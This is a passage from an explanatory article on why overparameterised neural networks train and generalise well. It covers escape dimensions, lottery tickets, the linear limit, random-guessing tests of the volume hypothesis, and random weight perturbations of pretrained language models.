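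With several inputs, $h$ becomes a matrix, which can be positive in some directions and negative in others. Ding, Li and Sun (2026) proved the exact conditions for minima and saddles in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*. If the matrix at a local minimum has both signs, every point on the line is a saddle. If it has only one sign, the line contains both minima and saddles, depending on $\gamma$. A saddle of the narrow network yields only saddles. So the common claim that widening a network turns every minimum into a saddle is slightly too strong.

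Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, tested how often the leftover minima cause trouble by training many networks of one to five hidden units on a problem with two inputs and one output. Without biases (constants added to each unit's input), 10% to 30% of runs settled on a stretch of minima between duplicated units. With biases, almost all of these traps disappeared. The old intuition about directions still partly holds, since a matrix with more rows has more chances of containing a way down, but the relevant number is the count of weights going into one unit, not the billions in the whole model.

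### Escape dimensions

In *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) build a general explanation on this mechanism, calling the new downhill directions "escape dimensions". They start from theorems by Fukumizu and Amari, who showed in 2000 that points of zero gradient persist in wider networks as lines or larger sets, and worked out when a minimum of the narrower network becomes a saddle. Petzka and Sminchisescu extended these results to networks of any depth in 2021. Each redundant unit can add as many escape dimensions as it has parameters, so a minimum of a narrow network becomes easier to leave as the network grows.

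Their example uses a teacher network with four hidden units and a student with three. The student stops at a mean squared error of about $10^{-4}$. The researchers then go back to the student's starting weights, split its third unit almost evenly and train again. The two copies move together until the loss is close to where the three-unit student stopped. They then separate, the loss falls further, and all four units converge to the teacher's weights.

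A three-unit student has too few units to copy this teacher, so the example shows a way out of a minimum but not a benefit of spare width. A second example does show that benefit. A four-unit student, which could have copied the teacher, also got stuck, and adding a fifth unit let it reach a lower loss before it stopped at another local minimum. One extra unit provides a way out of one minimum, and nobody can tell in advance how many minima a network will need to escape.

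A 2021 count by Şimşek and colleagues suggests why adding width should eventually make training unlikely to get stuck. Suppose a task needs four hidden units. A four-unit network has 24 perfect solutions, which differ only in the order of the units. It also has 51 families of saddles, where some units are duplicates and the network behaves like the best smaller one. Of these, 36 correspond to a network of three units, 14 to two and 1 to one. With five units, there are 181 families of saddles and 360 of perfect solutions. With six, there are 603 and 3,720.

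Perfect solutions outnumber saddles in wide networks because a spare unit can be added to a perfect solution in more ways. The spare unit can copy a useful one, or it can have any input weights as long as its output weight is zero. The second option generally fails at a saddle because errors remain, and if the new unit responds to them, the loss has a non-zero slope with respect to that unit's output weight. For larger tasks, perfect solutions outnumber saddles once the network is about 1.5 times as wide as necessary.

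Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner note that this count leaves out points of zero gradient that do not come from duplicated units, and that it does not measure how much of the parameter space leads to each solution. But they report a matching trend in training. They trained 50 student networks at each of several widths to imitate a network with 30 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits. At slightly more than 30 units, a few students reached a low loss and most stopped at a higher one. The number that reached a low loss grew steadily with width.

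### The lottery-ticket explanation

A better-known rival explanation comes from experiments by Frankle and Carbin in 2019. They took trained networks, removed most of the connections, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained the smaller networks alone. These did as well as the full networks. Frankle and Carbin called such subnetworks winning tickets, and many later experiments have confirmed that they exist.

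Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that gradient descent finds and trains a subnetwork that happens to start from good weights, and that large networks train easily because they contain more candidate subnetworks. They described this conjecture as untested. Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner collected about 40 statements from papers, lectures and websites that explain the success of large networks this way. Some of these statements treat the conjecture as established.

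If the conjecture were literally true, a network that contains a winning ticket would always succeed. To test this, they trained 100 four-unit students on a task that needs four units and kept the starting weights of seven that solved it. They then added one unit with random weights to each of these winning tickets and trained the five-unit network, repeating this with 30 different random units. Only about 65% of the runs succeeded. The added unit changes the network's errors, and therefore the gradient of every other unit, so the ticket's weights no longer change as they did when it solved the task alone.

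They also trained 4,000 networks of each width to measure how the failure rate falls as width increases. A seven-unit network contains 35 different groups of four units. If half of all four-unit networks failed and the groups were independent tickets, all 35 would fail only about once in 34 billion runs. The measured failure rate fell far more slowly than this kind of calculation predicts. Counting only groups that share no units predicts a decline slightly slower than the measured one, while treating each unit as a separate ticket predicts one that is too fast. A much weaker version of the lottery explanation could therefore still fit the measurements.

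The evidence from a larger network is more mixed. The researchers took winning tickets from a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and put back some of the removed connections. When they chose the new weights to oppose the ticket's first step as strongly as possible, accuracy dropped in most cases. When the new weights were random, the tickets did at least as well as before. The first result shows that a winning ticket does not guarantee success. But the rest of an ordinary network starts from random weights, so the second result is more relevant to normal training.

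Lucky starting weights may thus still matter, even if subnetworks do not train independently. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, studied a small artificial task in which they could follow each feature through training. The features in winning tickets began close to their final form. Training completed some of these early features and discarded others, mostly in units where many features competed for space. In their account, a winning ticket is a set of good starting positions that interfere little with one another. This is compatible with escape dimensions, because the starting weights can influence which solution a network reaches while the extra width keeps it from getting stuck on the way.

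### When a network behaves like a linear model

In the limit of extreme width, each weight hardly has to move, so training nearly follows a linear model. This makes the loss landscape simple enough to prove that training doesn't get stuck.

Suppose the output is the sum of $N$ units, each scaled by $1/\sqrt N$ so that the total stays moderate at the start. Changing one unit's input weight by a small amount $d$ changes the output by about $d/\sqrt N$. If all $N$ units cooperate, the total change is $\sqrt N\,d$, so to change the output by 1, each weight has to move by only $1/\sqrt N$. With 10,000 units that is 0.01. The nonlinear part of each unit's response is proportional to $d^2$, and over all units it adds up to at most about $N\times\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\times\frac1N=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}$, or 0.01 again. As $N$ grows, this correction vanishes and only the linear part remains:

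$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The network is now linear in its weights, though still nonlinear in its input $x$. Its squared error is therefore bowl-shaped, like that of the café prices, possibly with flat directions along the bottom, and has no local minima above the lowest loss. If the model also has enough independent directions to fit any set of labels, gradient descent with small steps brings the error to zero.

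This is the same regime of nearly fixed weights in which networks learn smooth patterns first, and it leaves out feature learning. Whether a very wide network enters this regime also depends on how its output is scaled. With a different scaling, the weights move a long way, and theorists have proved that training still reaches a global minimum under certain conditions. Because practical networks learn features, the linear limit shows that easy training is possible in principle but doesn't explain how it happens in those networks.

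### Paths between separate solutions

Extra width also connects solutions that would otherwise be separated by high loss. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by $ab$ and has to output 1 for an input of 1. Both $a=b=1$ and $a=b=-1$ are solutions, but any continuous path between them passes through $a=0$, where the output is 0 and the loss is 1.

If we now add a second pair of weights, the model multiplies its input by $ab+cd$. Starting from $a=b=1$ and $c=d=0$, we can lower $a$ and $b$ to 0 while raising $c$ and $d$ to 1, then lower $a$ and $b$ to −1 while returning $c$ and $d$ to 0, keeping $ab+cd=1$ throughout. The loss stays at zero along the whole path because $cd$ makes up the difference while $a$ and $b$ change sign.

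Draxler and colleagues reported in 2018 that similar paths connect solutions from separate training runs of large networks, with almost no rise in loss along the way. The paths are usually curved. Halfway along the straight line between two networks, the loss can be high simply because the same units are in a different order, and matching up the units first lowers it. Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner argue that the highest points on these paths are saddles inherited from slightly narrower networks, and that in a wide network these saddles already have very low loss.

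Such a path makes it easier for training to reach a good solution, but two networks on it can still give different answers on new data.

### Where width does not help

Narrow networks do get stuck. Only seven of the 100 four-unit student networks found the solution to a task they were just large enough to solve. In the worst case, finding the best weights is computationally intractable even for a network of three units.

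Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues found that some traps are long channels in the loss landscape, along which the loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly. In such a channel, the input weights of two units become ever more alike, while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. Together, the two units approximate a derivative of the activation function $\sigma$. For example, $100\,\sigma(z+0.01)-100\,\sigma(z)$ is close to $\sigma'(z)$, and the match improves as 100 becomes 1,000 and 0.01 becomes 0.001. A substantial share of runs ended in a channel on every dataset they tried, including runs with several hidden layers. A channel looks like an ordinary flat minimum, so training can appear to have converged while the output weights are still growing. The final losses were about as good as those of ordinary minima, so the channels may do little harm.

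Even when training can escape a plateau, it may not do so quickly. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) analysed networks whose units square their input and which see each example only once. Adding units reduced the time spent on the first plateau only modestly.

For some targets, no practical width is enough. Suppose the label is the parity of an unknown subset of 50 yes-or-no inputs, +1 if the subset contains an even number of ones and −1 if it contains an odd number. There are $2^{50}$ possible subsets. With squared error, the label $y$ affects the slope for a weight $\theta$ only through the average of

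$$y\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}$$

over all inputs, which measures how well the target correlates with the network's sensitivity to that weight. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they have zero correlation with each other, and no single pattern can resemble many of them. In fact the squared correlations of a pattern with all $2^{50}$ parities add up to the pattern's own average square. For a typical parity, the correlation is therefore about $2^{-25}$, or 3 in 100 million, relative to the size of the pattern. Detecting such a weak signal among random examples takes on the order of $2^{50}$ of them, about a million billion.

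Adding units doesn't help, because the slope of the loss along each new weight is as uninformative as the slopes along the existing ones. The loss remains almost perfectly flat in every useful direction. The problem is much easier if the subset is known to be small. For example, 50 inputs contain only 1,225 pairs, so a typical signal for a pair is about a million times stronger.

A wide network could still memorise the parities of 50,000 fixed examples, just as it can memorise random labels. Splitting a unit opens a path to lower loss whatever the labels are, and the linear limit can fit any labels. Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner therefore limit their theory to trainability. For slack to explain generalisation as well, solutions that predict well must also fill most of the parameter space that fits the training data, which the escape argument does not establish.

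## Replacing gradient descent with random guessing

According to the volume hypothesis, most of the weight settings that fit the training data also predict well on unseen data. The most direct test is to guess the weights at random instead of using gradient descent.

### Guess and check

"Volume" here means probability. Suppose someone draws many random weight settings from a fixed distribution and discards every setting that gets a training example wrong. The volume of a group of settings is its share of those that remain. The hypothesis holds for a particular network and dataset if settings with low error on new data have a much larger share than all the others.

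*Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) proposed the idea before it was named, arguing that the regions around good minima have far more volume than those around poor ones. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* attributes this difference to the high dimension of the parameter space. Small differences in width multiply across dimensions, so a region that is 1% wider than another in each of 10,000 directions has $1.01^{10{,}000}$, or about $10^{43}$, times the volume.

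Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, named the hypothesis and tested it with a procedure they called guess and check. The procedure draws all the weights at random, keeps the network if it classifies every training example correctly, and otherwise draws again. It uses no gradients and no information from failed guesses. In terms of Bayes' rule, it samples functions from the prior defined by randomly drawn weights and keeps the first one with a likelihood of 1.

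Guess and check separates the architecture's contribution from the optimiser's because its outcome depends only on the architecture, the distribution of the weights and the data. If guessed networks do better than chance on new examples, gradient descent cannot be the reason. Any further improvement from SGD, with the same architecture and the same examples, comes from the optimiser.

The drawback is the number of guesses required. A function that answers by coin flips has a $2^{-n}$ chance of fitting $n$ examples from two classes, so it takes about 65,000 guesses to fit 16 examples and 4 billion to fit 32. For the 50,000 photographs of the random-label experiment, the number of guesses would have more than 15,000 digits. Random networks are biased toward simple functions, which changes these odds, but the number of guesses still grows exponentially with the number of examples, and even faster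 with ten classes. Experiments with actual guessing have therefore used two classes and at most 32 training examples.

### An indirect comparison with 10,000 images

A few years before these experiments, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) calculated what random sampling would find instead of doing the sampling. An infinitely wide network with random weights is equivalent to a Gaussian process, and there are formulas for conditioning a Gaussian process on data. Researchers can therefore sample from the networks that fit the data without generating and discarding those that don't.

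They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They repeated the training a million times from different random weights and recorded the network's answers on the same 100 test images. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible sets of answers. They then drew a million sets of answers from the Gaussian process.

The two methods gave very similar results. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The same few tens of answer sets accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and the frequencies of the most common sets usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a text network on film reviews, and for other optimisers such as Adam. When they changed the architecture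 by adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest signal in each small patch of an image, the most accurate set of answers became more common under both methods. They concluded that the architecture is the main source of the inductive bias and that the optimiser makes second-order differences.

The agreement is less surprising than the figure of $10^{30}$ makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so the frequency of a whole set of answers can be roughly calculated from how often each image is misclassified. The agreement therefore mainly required the same images, out of the 100, to be hard for both SGD and the Gaussian process.

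The calculation also differs from guess and check in that it describes infinitely wide networks, whose internal representations stay fixed. In the comparison above, it also required outputs close to +1 for one class and −1 for the other, whereas guess and check accepts any output with the correct sign. That requirement keeps the training examples well away from the boundary between the classes, which mattered in the later dispute.

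### The first experiments with real guesses

Chiang and colleagues tested the hypothesis without such approximations. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters, and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The network could classify all the training images correctly while misclassifying all 10,000 test images. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The guessed networks predicted much better than linear models and, according to Chiang and colleagues, about as well as networks trained with SGD.

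To test larger training sets, the researchers used two other gradient-free methods. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search looks for improvements near the best solution so far. Networks trained with either method generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. But both methods move step by step from one setting of the weights to the next and may have their own biases, so, as the researchers acknowledged, these results do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

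Chiang and colleagues compared guessing with SGD only among networks with similar losses. They rescaled each layer's weights before calculating the loss, because scaling up the weights of a network that classifies every training image correctly lowers its loss without changing any answer. According to the slides for their talk *Loss landscape is all you need*, SGD would do much better if the losses were not matched, because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

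This grouping can hide the optimiser's contribution, which the experiment should measure. If the optimiser helps by finding solutions with a lower rescaled loss, comparing only networks with equal losses removes that effect.

### Better starting weights for SGD

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and found that the result depended on the starting weights. They used 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and produced 2,000 LeNets with each method. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and guessing 82.8%. They then started SGD from Kaiming initialisation, the usual choice, which makes the weights smaller when a unit has more inputs. SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while guessing did no better than before.

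Large starting weights make SGD stop too early. As in linear classifiers, an example's effect on the weights shrinks exponentially as its score rises, and is about 60 million times weaker at a score of 20 than at a score of 2. Large weights produce large scores, so the gradient almost vanishes as soon as SGD has classified every image correctly. The boundary between the classes then stays where it is, often very close to some of the images. With smaller weights, training continues and moves the boundary away from those images. The size of the weights doesn't affect guessing, because multiplying all the weights in one of these ReLU layers by the same positive factor changes the size of the scores but not which is higher.

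In another test, Peleg and Hein used guessed networks that already fitted the data as starting points for SGD. Training improved nearly all of them, and they ended up about as accurate as networks trained from ordinary starting weights. So SGD moves towards better solutions even among those that make no training errors.

The strong form of the volume hypothesis is false in this experiment. A typical network that fits the data has an error of about 17%, compared with about 4% for one trained by SGD. But architecture still contributes a great deal, since a network found by random guessing is about 33 points more accurate than the 50% expected by chance. SGD adds another 13 or 14 points.

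Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks, comparing LeNets, fully connected networks and small residual networks. Making the networks wider improved the accuracy of SGD but hardly changed the accuracy of guessing or the probability that a random network fits the training images. Chiang and colleagues had reported that guessing improves with width, but that result, too, relied on comparing networks with similar rescaled losses. When Peleg and Hein rescaled the loss by how sensitive the outputs are to the input, the trend reversed. They therefore based their main conclusions on average accuracy, which needs no rescaling.

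Extra layers made guessing less accurate, and SGD's accuracy either stayed the same or fell too. Because both methods showed the effect, Peleg and Hein attributed it to the architecture. Random deep networks were also less likely to fit the training images, which they took as a sign that extra layers produce more complex functions. Another possible reason comes from the theory of infinitely wide ReLU networks, in which extra layers strengthen the bias toward giving nearly all inputs the same answer. A network that always gives the same answer cannot fit images from two classes. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks perform well when they have enough data.

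### Why random solutions can predict well

Several theorems, based mainly on a counting argument, show that random solutions can generalise. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) assume that a small network, the teacher, produced all the labels. They fit a larger network, the student, by guess and check, drawing random weights until a set fits the examples.

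Let $p$ be the probability that a random student computes exactly the same function as the teacher. On average, such a student turns up after $1/p$ guesses, and it fits any training set. Guess and check therefore stops after about $1/p$ guesses at most, and these random functions do not depend on the data. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of all inputs fits $n$ examples with a probability of at most $e^{-\epsilon n}$. The chance that any of the $1/p$ functions is this inaccurate and still fits is therefore at most about $e^{-\epsilon n}/p$, which becomes small once

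$$n>\frac{\ln(1/p)}{\epsilon}.$$

As in the Occam bound, the guarantee is strong because there are few candidates.

We still need to show that $p$ is not too small. In a network with one hidden layer, a student can copy the teacher by giving some of its units the teacher's weights and setting the outgoing weights of all its other units to zero. The incoming weights of those other units can then take any value.

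Suppose there are 100 inputs, the teacher has 5 hidden units and the student has 1,000, and each weight can take one of 16 values, including zero. The student has 101,000 weights. It copies the teacher if 500 incoming and 5 outgoing weights match the teacher's and the other 995 outgoing weights are zero. That fixes 1,500 weights and leaves 99,500 free, so $p$ is at least $16^{-1500}$. About 42,000 examples are enough to guarantee an error below 10% with 99% confidence. The same kind of guarantee based on all 101,000 weights would need about 2.8 million examples.

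So the number of examples needed depends mainly on the size of the teacher, even though guess and check has no rule that favours small networks. The proof also shows that the share of inaccurate networks among those that fit shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. In deeper networks, students with one extra scaling parameter per unit do particularly well, because setting it to zero switches off the whole unit.

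Nobody knows whether real tasks have such small teachers. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small a teacher would have to be for their formula to give the error rates that real networks reach on ImageNet. To match ResNet50, a standard network with an error of about 25%, the teacher would need to be about 5% as wide as ResNet50 and have roughly 159,000 parameters. Nobody has found a network of that size that labels all the images correctly. The researchers point out that ordinary training might not find one even if it existed, because narrow networks are hard to train.

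Their results for deep networks also require weights with a limited set of values. If weights can take any value in an interval, the chance that one is exactly zero is nil, so the counting argument breaks down. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solved this by showing that the student can still compute nearly the same function when every weight varies a little around the value it needs. Together, these small ranges have a positive volume. If a teacher of width $w$ and depth $d$ explains the data, a random student of width $W$ and depth $D$ that fits $n$ examples has an error of at most roughly

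$$\frac{wdWD}{n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The factor $d$ appears because small changes in the weights can grow from layer to layer. For a teacher 10 units wide and 3 layers deep and a student 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep, $wdWD$ is 300,000, while the student has about 10 million weights.

Madhow and Wang also allow for incorrect labels. Their proof adds a part to the teacher that memorises the wrong labels and barely affects other inputs. If $m$ labels are wrong, the limit on the error rises to roughly $W(wD+m)d/n$. This guarantee can be very weak for a wide network. With 1% of the labels wrong and a width of 1,000, the term for the wrong labels alone is at least 10, which makes the limit uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

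### When extra width defeats guessing

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved that guessing can also fail completely. The paper studied matrix factorisation, where a chain of weight matrices must reconstruct a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements. Guess and check accepts a chain if its training loss is below a fixed threshold.

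Four numbers are enough to illustrate the effect of width:

$$\begin{pmatrix}v&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Three entries of the table are known to be 1, and the network has to predict the fourth, $v$. If the network has two layers and one hidden unit, the table is a column of two numbers times a row of two numbers. If three entries of such a table are 1, the fourth must be 1 too, so every guess that fits the known entries also gets $v$ right. With 1,000 hidden units, each entry is the sum of 1,000 random products. The four sums are almost independent, so guesses that match the three known entries have practically random values of $v$.

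Alexander and colleagues proved that, for chains of any fixed depth, the guesses that fit the data become no better at predicting than a single random guess made without any data as the width $k$ grows and the data stay the same. If the random weights follow a bell curve, the remaining difference is at most on the order of $1/\sqrt k$. An earlier theorem shows that, under certain conditions, gradient descent with small starting weights recovers the table at any width in a two-layer linear network. Together, these results give the first proven case in which gradient descent generalises and guessing does not.

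Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices stretches some directions much more than others, and each additional factor makes one direction more dominant. The product is therefore close to a table of rank one. If the true table also has rank one, nearly every guess that fits the measurements is close to it. Alexander and colleagues proved that the probability of a poor guess falls at least as fast as $1/d$, where $d$ is the depth. The architecture's bias happens to match the target in this case, and the theorem doesn't cover true tables of higher rank.

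In experiments with five-by-five tables and 15 measurements, guessing got worse with width and better with depth, while gradient descent generally did well across widths and depths. Networks with leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that the proofs do not cover, showed the same trends, although gradient descent was less accurate with it. The theorem on width applies only to activation functions that are symmetric about zero, such as tanh, and the theorem on depth applies only to linear networks whose products have been rescaled to a fixed size. The proofs also contain unknown constants, so they give little information about networks of moderate size.

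These results need not contradict the guarantees for random students, because Alexander and colleagues widen the network while keeping the data fixed. The limit $wdWD/n$ grows in proportion to the student's width, so keeping it low requires more data as the network gets wider. With fixed data, the limit exceeds 1 at some width and no longer guarantees anything, so guessing can become as bad as chance.

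The theorem on width is compatible with the Gaussian process that made only 1.61% errors on digits, even though both describe infinitely wide random networks, because their inputs differ. In matrix factorisation, each column of the table is the network's response to an input with a single 1 in its own position, so no two different inputs share a nonzero entry. In a very wide network with a symmetric activation, the responses to such inputs are independent. Two images of the digit 7, however, share many bright pixels, and random networks tend to give similar answers to similar images, so fitting one image provides information about the other.

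The results on depth conflict more directly. Extra layers helped guessing in matrix factorisation but hurt it in Peleg and Hein's image networks. In both cases depth changes which functions random weights are likely to produce, and whether that helps depends on the target.

### What changes with more data

By 2026, experimental results also conflicted. With at most 32 training images, guessing was clearly worse than SGD. But another group had used methods from molecular physics to estimate volumes for larger training sets, and found that most low-loss solutions predicted at least as well as networks trained by SGD. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the number of training examples explained the disagreement, and studied training sets of intermediate size.

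They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which estimates volumes too small to find by guessing. It moves through the space of weights, changing a few at a time, and records the training and test accuracy at every step. It also estimates the volume of weight space for each combination of the two accuracies. Each visit to a combination raises its estimate, and the algorithm is less likely to accept a move to a combination with a higher estimate, so it soon shifts from common combinations to rarer ones. Once it visits all of them about equally often, the estimates give the relative sizes of the volumes. The largest run took 645 hours.

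To make this feasible, Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights were all +1 or −1. They trained a basic network with 75,958 weights on 30, 300 or 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST, and also tested a wider network, a deeper one and a set of clothing images. For random sampling, they used the most common test accuracy among all the networks that fit every training image. They compared this with the accuracy from gradient descent adapted to binary weights, using either all the images at each step or small batches.

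| Training images (MNIST, basic network) | Random sampling | Gradient descent, all images | SGD, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Gradient descent on all the images was about 30 percentage points ahead of random sampling with 30 images, and 13.5 points ahead with 600. The gap narrowed between 30 and 300 images for every network and dataset. Between 300 and 600 it usually narrowed further, but widened in 4 of 12 comparisons. The networks that fit the training data also became more alike in test accuracy as the data grew, so a randomly sampled one was increasingly likely to have a typical accuracy.

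Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This would explain the conflicting experiments, but their figures support it less clearly than the shrinking accuracy gap suggests, because any gap in percentage points must eventually shrink as accuracies approach 100%. In the table, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. Compared with small-batch SGD, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. Even with 600 images, random sampling was still 5 to 14 percentage points less accurate than gradient descent in every case. We don't know whether it would catch up with 50,000 images, and networks with ordinary continuous weights may behave differently.

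Random sampling usually worked better in wider networks in these experiments, and extra depth had mixed effects, unlike in the work of Peleg and Hein. Pakman and colleagues attribute the difference to the particular networks and datasets. The effects of width and depth on guessing have differed between image networks, binary networks and matrix factorisation, so none of these trends is likely to be general.

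They also argue that the volume hypothesis follows from simplicity bias rather than competing with it. Whether a solution generalises depends on the unseen data as well as the network, so the architecture alone cannot determine whether good solutions have a large volume. The architecture's preference for simple functions gives them a large volume only if the target is simple. The teacher-student proofs fit this view because they require a small teacher. If this argument is right, slack explains generalisation only through simplicity.

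### How improbable a trained network is

Random sampling can also be used to measure individual networks. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* starts from a trained network and moves away from it in random directions until the network's behaviour changes by more than a set amount. The distances indicate how large the surrounding region is, and therefore how likely random weights are to land in it. With so many dimensions, a region 1% wider in every direction can be vastly larger, so a few unusually long directions can account for almost all the volume. Random sampling nearly always misses these directions, so the method uses gradients to look for them.

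The estimated probability falls exponentially as training proceeds. Networks that memorise their training data without generalising have smaller volumes than networks that generalise, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But training on real data also moves weights from the large regions of very simple functions to much smaller ones, so a small probability alone doesn't mean that a network is bad.

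Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured these volumes around networks trained on different numbers of images. Networks trained on more images occupied smaller volumes, roughly following a power law. These networks also predict better, so a larger volume does not indicate a better solution when the training sets differ. Some sharp minima, which lie in narrow regions of the loss landscape, generalise well, but training on little data is unlikely to find them because their volumes are small.

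More data make these solutions easier to find by ruling out other solutions. Each new training example excludes some weight settings, so the low-loss region around a solution can shrink but not grow. A crude solution that fits 60 images will probably fail on many of the next 540, so its region shrinks rapidly, while the region around a better solution shrinks much less. Fan and colleagues found that the network trained on 60 images had the largest low-loss volume when they measured loss on those 60, but the network trained on all 600 had the largest when they measured it on 600.

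This is compatible with the volume hypothesis, which compares solutions to the same training set. It also helps explain why more data improve generalisation, which a simple preference for flat minima does not. However, these measurements cover only the regions around networks that gradient descent found, and a region that no training run reached could be larger than all of them. Nobody can sample the whole parameter space of a network of practical size, so tests of random search have to start near trained weights.

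## What random changes to a pretrained model reveal

Random search has almost no chance of finding the weights of a large language model from scratch, but it can improve a model that gradient descent has already trained. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of pretrained models and found that many altered copies of large models did better than the original on a given task. This suggests a great deal of high-dimensional slack around such models, although later work has attributed much of the improvement to other causes.

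### How often a random change helps

Gan and Isola used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, which had also had some post-training. They changed every weight by a random amount from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.001. If $s(\theta)$ is the score of a model with weights $\theta$, and $\epsilon$ is the random change, the solution density is the probability that the score rises by at least a margin $m$:

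$$\delta(m)=P\left[s(\theta+\epsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\right].$$

On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the share of altered copies that at least matched the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where a model has to combine numbers such as 100, 50, 6 and 3 arithmetically to reach a target such as 950, it rose from 8% to 60%. The share also rose with model size when Gan and Isola counted only copies that beat the original by several percentage points.

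The right baseline for these figures is 50%. If the score changed in proportion to the change in weights, $\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ would have opposite effects, so half of all random changes would help. A density near zero means noise of this size nearly always damages a small model. Most of the rise could therefore come from larger models tolerating noise better. Only the part above 50% suggests that the original weights scored slightly lower on that task than most nearby weights. This can happen because pretraining lowers an average loss over varied text, and the best weights for the average need not be the best for any one task.

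Gan and Isola ranked 500 altered copies on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry to find out whether the same changes help with everything. They subtracted the average correlation between the rankings from 1, which gives 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. This value rose with model size, which counts against the idea that a better all-round model lies nearby. Gan and Isola call the altered copies specialists, but unrelated rankings show only that a change that helps with arithmetic is, on average, neither good nor bad for chemistry. Noise in the scores also makes the rankings look less related than they are.

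### Choosing and combining the best guesses

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt. It makes 5,000 copies of a model, changes each one randomly, scores them on 200 examples and keeps the best 50, which then answer new questions by majority vote. They compared it with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that make rewarded answers more likely, and gave each method the same amount of computation for training. The table gives the accuracy of OLMo3-7B-Instruct, a model with public training data.

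| Method | Countdown | Competition mathematics | Programming | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8% | 60.6% | 65.9% | 27.2% |
| Original model, majority vote | 66.8% | 61.5% | 60.5% | 30.2% |
| PPO | 69.0% | 63.1% | 67.7% | 40.2% |
| GRPO | 68.5% | 63.5% | 70.8% | 51.0% |
| RandOpt | 85.0% | 73.7% | 75.1% | 43.0% |

The comparison gives RandOpt an advantage because it combines 50 answers to each question, while the models trained with PPO and GRPO give only one. When Gan and Isola used voting with those models too, the models' accuracy on Countdown rose to about 79%. But RandOpt's improvement does not depend entirely on voting at test time. A single model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to imitate its 50 best copies, scored 74.9% on GSM8K, compared with 76.4% for voting among the copies and 58.8% for the original model.

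Some of the gain comes from better formatting. The marking program for GSM8K rejects a correct number unless it comes after the required symbol. For a model with 3 billion parameters, RandOpt fixed the format of answers to 19.0% of the questions and found the right number for another 12.3%, while 0.7% became wrong. Formatting therefore accounted for about three fifths of the newly accepted answers. It also accounted for a large part of GRPO's gain.

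### The same gains without changing the weights

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the large gains and then tested whether they had anything to do with the weights. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score before choosing the next one. Dufour and colleagues left the weights alone and added a random bonus or penalty to each token's score. Each set of bonuses and penalties stayed the same for every question. They then chose the best sets and combined the resulting answers by vote, as in RandOpt.

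With 1,000 guesses for each method, this method raised OLMo's accuracy on competition mathematics from 63.3% to 81.3%, while changing the weights raised it to 74.7%. With 5,000 guesses, there was no statistically significant difference between the two methods in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each method was better in three of the other six.

A random preference for some tokens makes the model word its reasoning differently, which gives the vote varied attempts even though the preference contains no mathematics. If 40% of the attempts reach the right answer and the rest scatter over many wrong ones, a vote among 50 attempts will almost always be right. When Dufour and colleagues took an ordinary vote among random answers from the unchanged model, it scored 92.1% on Countdown, compared with 91.7% for the altered weights. Gan and Isola had found much less benefit from ordinary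 voting, probably because they sampled the answers differently.

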